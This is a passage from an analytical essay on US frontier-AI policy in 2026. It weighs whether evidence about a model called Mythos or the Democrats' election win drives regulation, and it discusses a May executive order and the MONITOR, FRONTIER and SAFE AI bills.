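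The events suggest that evidence determined when the administration acted and, for the most part, which dangers it addressed. Because of its political commitments, it asked companies to cooperate rather than requiring them to by law. This is close to what one would expect of a government very reluctant to regulate: when stronger evidence made some precautions worthwhile, it chose those that involved the least regulation.

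A serious difficulty with this reading is that officials drafted the May order in private. Nobody outside knows which results they saw, or whether some of them had wanted such a system before Mythos and used the model as an opportunity. If some had, the model would have opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, and the evidence would have mattered more for giving officials a chance to act than for changing their minds.

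### The new Congress as a test

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president. The party argues that AI's rapid growth requires action (Broadband Breakfast, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has promised that Congress will use the term SI only for models close to real superintelligence. Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

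Three more detailed proposals were already under discussion in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors include the Republican Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would require approval before every release of an advanced model, a requirement Trump ruled out in June. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although OpenAI and Google had asked Congress in 2025 to override them.

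If elections drive policy, these bills should advance quickly in January even if researchers find nothing new. Congress could not agree in September, but its membership will have changed. The election gave members only a modest mandate on AI, though. Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim and colleagues write for, judged in November that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

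Trump's own decision will be more revealing, because Congress needs either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. If he refused a binding law and then signed one soon after another serious incident, that would be fairly strong evidence that findings can change even the legal form of his policy. Signing one as part of a budget deal would show only that the Democrats had gained power.

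The task force's 120 days end about six weeks after the new Congress meets, so the effect of new evidence will be hard to separate from the effect of the change in Congress. The science advisers' report could be a clearer test. If they find that the biological danger has grown, the administration could extend its definition of a covered frontier model beyond hacking without Congress. The administration left biological weapons out of that definition in June 2026, when the public evidence was already strong enough to include them.
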